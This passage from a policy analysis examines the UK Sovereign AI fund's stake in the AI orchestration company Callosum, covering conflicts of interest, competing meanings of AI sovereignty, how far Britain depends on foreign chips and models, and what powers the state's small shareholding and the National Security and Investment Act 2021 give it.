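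Parliamentary committees have looked at the policy around the fund. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned in 2025 that Britain risked starting technology companies only for them to grow abroad, a concern that supports the fund's aim of keeping them at home. In a letter to the Commons science committee, DSIT set out to define sovereign AI capability and explain how to track it. After the July reorganisation, the committee's chair wrote to the three departments that had taken over most of DSIT's work (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Correspondence from Chair to Cabinet Office*, 2026).

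### Conflicts of interest

Suzanne Ashman joined the fund as managing partner in May. She had spent a decade investing in British startups and had been a general partner at LocalGlobe and Latitude, according to Sovereign AI (2026). In October The Citizens, a campaigning journalism group, reported overlaps between the fund's portfolio and companies her former firm had backed.

Some overlap is to be expected when a public fund hires an experienced investor, because both choose from the same small group of companies. But it can create a conflict of interest, because partners in venture firms often keep a share of the profits on old investments after they leave. If the state buys into one of those companies at a higher price, the earlier investors' shares rise in value on paper, and the new money may help the company survive.

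The fund's main safeguard is recusal, which means that a person with an interest in a decision takes no part in it. Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026), dated May, applies this to Ashman for any decision that might involve a real or perceived conflict with her personal or financial interests. According to the declaration, the permanent secretary, the department's most senior civil servant, agreed to the arrangements. According to a written answer in June, UK Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026), officials chose her from more than 60 candidates after a five-stage process, and ministers had no part in the appointment.

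The declaration doesn't name the companies concerned, so outsiders can't check whether Ashman stepped aside from a particular investment. The fund could solve this by publishing a list of recusals with each deal. Neither the declaration nor the written answer shows that she took part in a decision she should have left to others.

Neither document mentions Callosum. LocalGlobe isn't among the investors named in Callosum's two rounds. In April, the month before the fund announced Ashman's appointment, the government announced its plan to invest in Callosum.

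The state also has potential conflicts of interest, because it is both a shareholder in and a customer of Fractile and Olix. The December contracts average about £49 million for each of the three suppliers, several times the fund's usual maximum investment. The state would recover very little of any overpayment through a stake of 1% or less, so a more realistic danger is that officials who have publicly praised a company will hesitate to cancel its contract if the chips arrive late or perform badly. The same could happen with Callosum if it won work under the £100 million procurement scheme.

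## Does the stake make Britain less dependent on foreign AI suppliers?

Callosum presents its software as a defence against powerful suppliers. If customers can move AI work between models and chips, they can replace a supplier that raises its prices or stops selling, so no supplier holds what Callosum called a "chokepoint" in its August announcement on AlbionVC's site. In the same announcement, Jascha Achterberg said that sovereignty doesn't require owning a chip factory, only "never being hostage to one".

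When the government launched the Sovereign AI fund in April, it spoke of "reducing reliance on a small number of foreign tech giants", according to Computer Weekly's *UK’s Sovereign AI supports supercomputing and drug discovery AI startups*.

### What sovereignty can mean

AI sovereignty is a country's ability to obtain and use AI without depending on any one foreign supplier or government. For Achterberg, it means being able to switch suppliers, which a country could do without owning any AI companies.

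Some MPs care more about control of computing at home. Martin Wrigley, who sits on the Commons science committee, defined sovereign technology as something a foreign power could not switch off, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 10th March 2026* (2026). He cited the International Criminal Court, which he said had lost access to Microsoft systems, although Microsoft disputes that it cut off the court. The law firm Pinsent Masons uses a stricter definition, under which the infrastructure must be operated, housed and governed entirely within one jurisdiction. Work that Callosum sends to an American company's cloud fails that test, even if Callosum could easily send it elsewhere.

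A third goal is to own companies that other countries need. Sovereign AI aims for a "sovereign edge" in a few fields rather than a "sovereign wall" around the whole industry. When the fund backed the chip designer Olix, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said countries that build chips "will build leverage", according to the UK government. The International Trade Administration, an American agency, reports that British officials call sovereign AI a matter of "leverage, not control" and accept that Britain has no technology stack without American companies.

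Domestic control and the ability to switch suppliers can conflict. A country that fills its own data centres with Nvidia GPUs gains control at home but depends more on one supplier. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* describes Nvidia as a main promoter and beneficiary of the idea that countries should own their AI. A British business that spreads its work over six foreign clouds can switch easily but controls none of them.

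When an MP asked how the fund had affected reliance on overseas AI infrastructure, Narayan replied that its purpose was to increase "resilience, choice and influence", but gave no assessment, according to Parallel Parliament. Ministers haven't said how they would measure progress towards any of these three aims. A week before Narayan's reply, a minister told the Lords that the government did not intend the fund to replace foreign cloud providers.

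### Substitutes at each layer

A British customer needs much more than Callosum's software to run an AI model, and some of the other layers are much harder to replace.

| Layer | Possible substitutes | Remaining foreign dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration software | Gimlet, Nvidia's Dynamo, a router built in-house | Chipmakers' own drivers and programming tools |
| Models | Open-weight models from China, France and the US | The most capable models run only on servers their American developers choose |
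| Chips | AMD, Cerebras, SambaNova, Rebellions; later perhaps Olix and Fractile | Most established makers are American |
| Chip manufacturing | Samsung or Intel for some designs | TSMC of Taiwan makes most advanced AI chips |
| Data centres | Public supercomputers, British and European operators | Amazon and Microsoft dominate the British cloud market |

Software is the easiest layer to replace, but a customer that builds everything around Callosum's APIs comes to depend on Callosum. The customer would be safer if it could keep running a copy of the software after Callosum closed or was sold. Callosum hasn't said whether its contracts allow this.

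Open-weight models offer good protection against a cut-off because a developer can't take back parameters that a customer has already downloaded. The developer can stop releasing new models, though, and many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese labs. Being able to switch between Chinese and American models also doesn't help customers who can't use foreign-built AI. Cosine, one of the companies the fund gave supercomputer time to, builds models for defence and other work where foreign-built AI is inadmissible, Computer Weekly reports.

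Three of Callosum's named chip partners are outside the United States: Rebellions in South Korea, Axelera in the Netherlands and Tendrils in Britain. Axelera's current chips are mainly for cameras, robots and other devices outside the data centre, so they could not take over much of the work of running large language models. Olix and Fractile are still developing their chips.

Using several chip brands protects buyers less than it seems to, because TSMC makes Nvidia's B200, Cerebras's wafers, AMD's data-centre GPUs and even Intel's Gaudi 3. The B200 and Gaudi 3 combination that did best in the study by Asgar and colleagues therefore relies on a single manufacturer. Rebellions uses Samsung, a real alternative to TSMC, but both manufacturers need ASML's lithography machines from the Netherlands for their most advanced chips.

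The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) accepts that Britain won't replicate the whole supply chain, and instead promises British designers better access to factories abroad. Callosum can choose between finished chips, but its software can't help if the factories stop making them.

Having data centres in Britain doesn't guarantee independence from foreign suppliers either, because an American company that runs one near London still has to obey American law. Oxford researchers told Parliament in July that the country hosts significant AI infrastructure but doesn't fully control enough of it to depend on "when it matters most", according to the University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* (2026).

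### If Britain lost an American chipmaker

If the United States stopped Cerebras from serving British customers, the loss would seriously test Callosum's claim, because Callosum's August results came from Cerebras's processors. Access through Cerebras's cloud could end the same day, though any machines that British customers owned would keep running at least until they needed parts or software updates.

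Overnight work could move with little harm. A company that processes 10,000 invoices a month, with 20,000 output tokens each, needs 200 million output tokens. If it used a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model, one B200 serving 30 requests at a time could in theory write 1,426 tokens per second, so the output would take

200,000,000 ÷ 1,426 ≈ 140,000 seconds, or 39 hours.

Reading the prompts would take at least another 17 hours. Even at half these theoretical speeds, one GPU would finish the month's invoices in about five days. The model would be the same, so the quality should be almost the same, with small differences from how the chips round numbers.

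Writing the output for one invoice would take about 200 seconds instead of 10, which a person watching the agent would notice. The customer could recover some of the speed by spreading the model over more GPUs, which costs more, or by using a smaller model, which may make more mistakes.

SambaNova's chips are another option. Callosum's long-document results imply that switching to them from Cerebras's would make each task take about 1.7 times as long but cost about 40% less. The effect on accuracy is unknown. SambaNova would be a good substitute if Cerebras ran short of chips, but both companies are American, so switching would not help if the US government banned sales by every American chipmaker.

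In that case, Britain could keep using the GPUs it already had and try to buy new chips from South Korea. Rebellions' Rebel-Quad can read 4,800 GB from memory per second, compared with 8,000 GB for a B200. For the 70 GB model, the maximum speed for one user would drop by about 40%, from 114 tokens per second to 69. Training a large model would be much harder to move to different chips, because it uses thousands of identical chips connected together.

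Callosum would have to prepare its software for the Korean chip before the crisis, since porting can take months. Customers would also need to reserve capacity, because everyone else who had lost American chips would want the Korean ones too. If a customer kept a fifth of its work on a second chip that cost 30% more, its total bill would rise by 6% (0.2 × 30%). That is a reasonable price for insurance, but customers might never pay it if they chose the cheapest chip for every task, as Callosum's software normally would.

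Britain has already temporarily lost access to foreign AI models. According to Darling's *Who owns the future?*, American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its most capable models from users worldwide for a short time in 2026. A separate American restriction on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 ended after twelve days, according to *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (Information Matters, 2026). Other chips would not have restored access, because customers didn't have the models' parameters.

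A router could have sent the difficult steps to an open-weight model instead. In the invented example of a three-step invoice, losing the expensive model would reduce the share of error-free invoices from 91% to 75%. At 10,000 invoices a month, staff would have to correct about 640 more invoices over twelve days. Most companies could tolerate that. They would have more trouble with jobs that only the best models can do, such as engineering projects that run for days.

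### Several suppliers but one government

Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting makes the main objection to relying on this sort of flexibility. He told SC Media UK, in *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan*, that businesses can reduce their dependence with open-weight models and systems that move between providers. But if foreign companies still control the most capable models, he said, a business has "operational sovereignty, but not strategic sovereignty".

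The same applies to chips, because suppliers that share a government can all disappear together. Suppose a customer can use any of three American chipmakers, and each has a 5% chance of being unable to supply it in a given year for reasons of its own. The chance that all three fail is

0.05³ = 0.0125%.

If there is also a 2% chance that Washington bans all three suppliers from selling to Britain, the chance of losing them all rises about 160-fold, to about 2%. A fourth American supplier would hardly reduce that chance, but a Korean supplier with its own 5% risk would reduce it to about 0.1%, provided the American ban didn't cover Korean chips. The ban might cover them, because American export rules can cover chips that foreign factories make with American tools or software, as they did for chips made for Huawei in 2020.

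These probabilities are invented, and a total ban on a close ally is unlikely. But in a July report, MPs on the science committee cited the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI as evidence of the danger, according to Information Matters. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the committee, warned that Britain could have its access cut off "at the whim of its partners", Computer Weekly reported. The committee did not ask Britain to build every part of the AI stack, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. Brookings (2026) argues that no country could, because AI depends on research, supply chains and data that cross borders. It recommends that governments learn to manage their dependence on one another.

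A customer can have bargaining power without being self-sufficient. Suppose it pays $1.00 per task, a rival would charge $1.10, and the work of moving adds 50 cents per task. The current supplier can raise its price to almost $1.60 before the customer gains by leaving. If Callosum's software cuts the cost of moving to 5 cents per task, that limit falls to $1.15. The customer benefits from the lower limit even if it never moves, and the rival doesn't have to be British.

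This works well against price rises and ordinary shortages, but less well against a foreign government, which may accept lost sales for its companies to get something it wants. To resist that pressure, Britain needs something of its own to withhold, or allies who will act with it. Arm, whose designs go into many of the world's processors, is the sort of company that could provide such leverage. Callosum isn't one yet, because a foreign customer that lost access to it could use Gimlet or Dynamo.

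Darling, who runs the campaign group The New Contract, wants Britain to combine its influence with that of the EU, Canada, Australia and Asian democracies, and to develop open models and infrastructure with them. Competition policy could also make it easier to switch suppliers, at little public cost. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025) recommends action against anti-competitive practices that lock customers into one company's systems. A rule that cut the fees for moving data between clouds would help British cloud customers, including those that never use Callosum.

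### What a small shareholder can stop

The state probably owns a few per cent of Callosum at most. Under British company law, a shareholder needs more than 25% of the votes to be sure of blocking a special resolution, which a company needs for major changes such as rewriting its articles. With 5%, a shareholder can make the directors call a shareholders' meeting. A smaller holder can vote, ask questions and go to court if the majority treats it unfairly, but it can't tell the directors where to hire people or put the company's headquarters.

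The government has separate powers under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which don't depend on owning shares.

| Event | A shareholder with 2% or 3% | The government under the 2021 Act |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign company buys Callosum | Can refuse to sell, unless the articles let the majority force it to | Can block the sale or impose conditions on national security grounds |
| Callosum's owners swap their shares for shares in a new American parent | Can object, with the same exception | Can review the change on the same grounds |
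| Callosum sells its technology but not its shares | Can do little | Can review the sale on the same grounds |
| The founders move staff and management abroad | Can object | Usually has no power, because nobody has acquired anything |

Startup investors usually agree to a "drag-along" clause, which forces small shareholders to sell when a large enough majority accepts an offer. If Callosum's articles contain one, the state could be forced to sell its shares in a takeover. A special right could change this. The government holds a single special share in each of BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce, which gives it powers over foreign control regardless of the size of its holding. Nobody has disclosed a similar right over Callosum.

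Buyers must notify the government before taking more than 25% of a company in certain sensitive fields, and a deal completed without the required approval is void. AI is one of the fields, but the original rules limited it to particular uses, such as robotics and cyber security. It isn't obvious that software for assigning AI work would count. Ministers can still review a deal that buyers didn't have to report, usually for up to five years after it closes. In 2022 they ordered Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, to sell at least 86% of Newport Wafer Fab, a Welsh chip factory it had taken over the year before.

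The Act therefore gives the state far more power over a takeover than a small shareholding does, but ministers can use it only to deal with a risk to national security, not to prevent the loss of jobs, taxes or a promising company. The Act was already in force in 2024 when the government let SoftBank of Japan buy the British AI chipmaker Graphcore. An American buyer for Callosum would probably have a good chance of approval too.

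Darling, citing freedom of information requests, reports that American owners control more than a third of the companies the fund has backed. He also says that the government attached no conditions and is therefore "helpless" to stop a company from moving or being sold to a large technology company. He is right about moves but overstates the case on sales, because the 2021 Act applies whatever terms the fund agreed. His count probably includes companies that received only supercomputer time. By early June the fund had named nine companies, six of which received only computing time. More than a third of nine would be at least four.

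The fund's rules allow American ownership. The UK government considers a company "anchored" in Britain if its founders, leadership, operating headquarters or a large part of its staff are there. Isomorphic Labs qualifies even though it is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Callosum's ownership appeared more British than Isomorphic's in May, when its two largest owners lived in the United Kingdom, according to CorpSignals.

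The fund could also have asked Callosum to commit to keeping research in Britain. Other national investment funds often seek such commitments, according to Bristows' *State capital meets supercomputing*. The request might have put off some founders, and a company as popular with investors as Callosum could have refused. But a promise to keep its main engineering team in Britain for, say, five years would deal with the one event in the table that the Act doesn't cover.

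### £500 million and the wider plan

SC Media UK refers to a £1.1 billion "AI sovereignty plan". The figure comes from the AI Hardware Plan, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published on 8 June.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Supercomputer that mixes different chips | £750 million |
| British Business Bank money for a hardware fund led by Playground Global | up to £150 million |
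| Hardware innovation | £120 million |
| Skills | £80 million |
| Hardware security research | £18 million |
| Total | £1,118 million |

The plan includes the £500 million Sovereign AI fund, but its other items reach the total without it, so the total and the fund together come to about £1.6 billion. Only £45 million of the skills money was new, according to the government press release *A decisive shift to power British AI*. The release also mentions a second £750 million supercomputer, in Edinburgh, which is easy to confuse with the first but isn't part of the plan.

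Koopman reported that the October Budget included more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology companies. Much of this has little to do with choosing suppliers. The security measures that HM Treasury listed before the Budget, for biological threats, cyber defence and AI model testing, total £415 million.

Darling wants more public computing and strict conditions on private companies that use public data, energy and land, but he doesn't estimate the cost of either. EuroStack, a 2025 proposal for European digital independence published by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, estimates a cost of about €300 billion over ten years. Britain's economy is a little under a fifth the size of the EU's, so a programme of the same relative size would cost roughly £50 billion, a hundred times the original fund. EuroStack covers much more than AI, including cloud services, networks and chip manufacturing,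 so it is closer to the "sovereign wall" that the fund rejects.

The fund's £500 million is about $680 million at August's exchange rate, while a leading-edge chip factory costs around $20 billion. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses came to £500 million about every six days in the third quarter of 2026. The fund can therefore help a few companies grow, but it can't pay for British replacements for the foreign models, chips and factories they rely on.

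Darling says restrictive cloud licensing costs Britain £500 million a year, a figure he attributes to the Competition and Markets Authority. It appears to come from an illustration in the regulator's 2025 decision on the cloud market. British customers spend around £10 billion a year on cloud services, so prices 5% above a competitive level would cost them about £500 million. That is an estimate of what weak competition might cost, not a measured overcharge. If it is roughly right, making it easier to change cloud providers could save customers as much each year as the fund originally had to invest in total.

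The supercomputer could do more than the shareholding to make switching practical. The government plans to spend £400 million on specialised chips for it, starting with £150 million for new inference chips. The December contracts with Fractile, Olix and Lumai, worth £146.8 million, are probably that first purchase. The rest will include what the government calls proven processors, which are likely to be American. In its hardware plan, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology cites Callosum as the kind of company that makes such mixed systems possible, but promises it no contract. The government expects the machine to be running in 2030.
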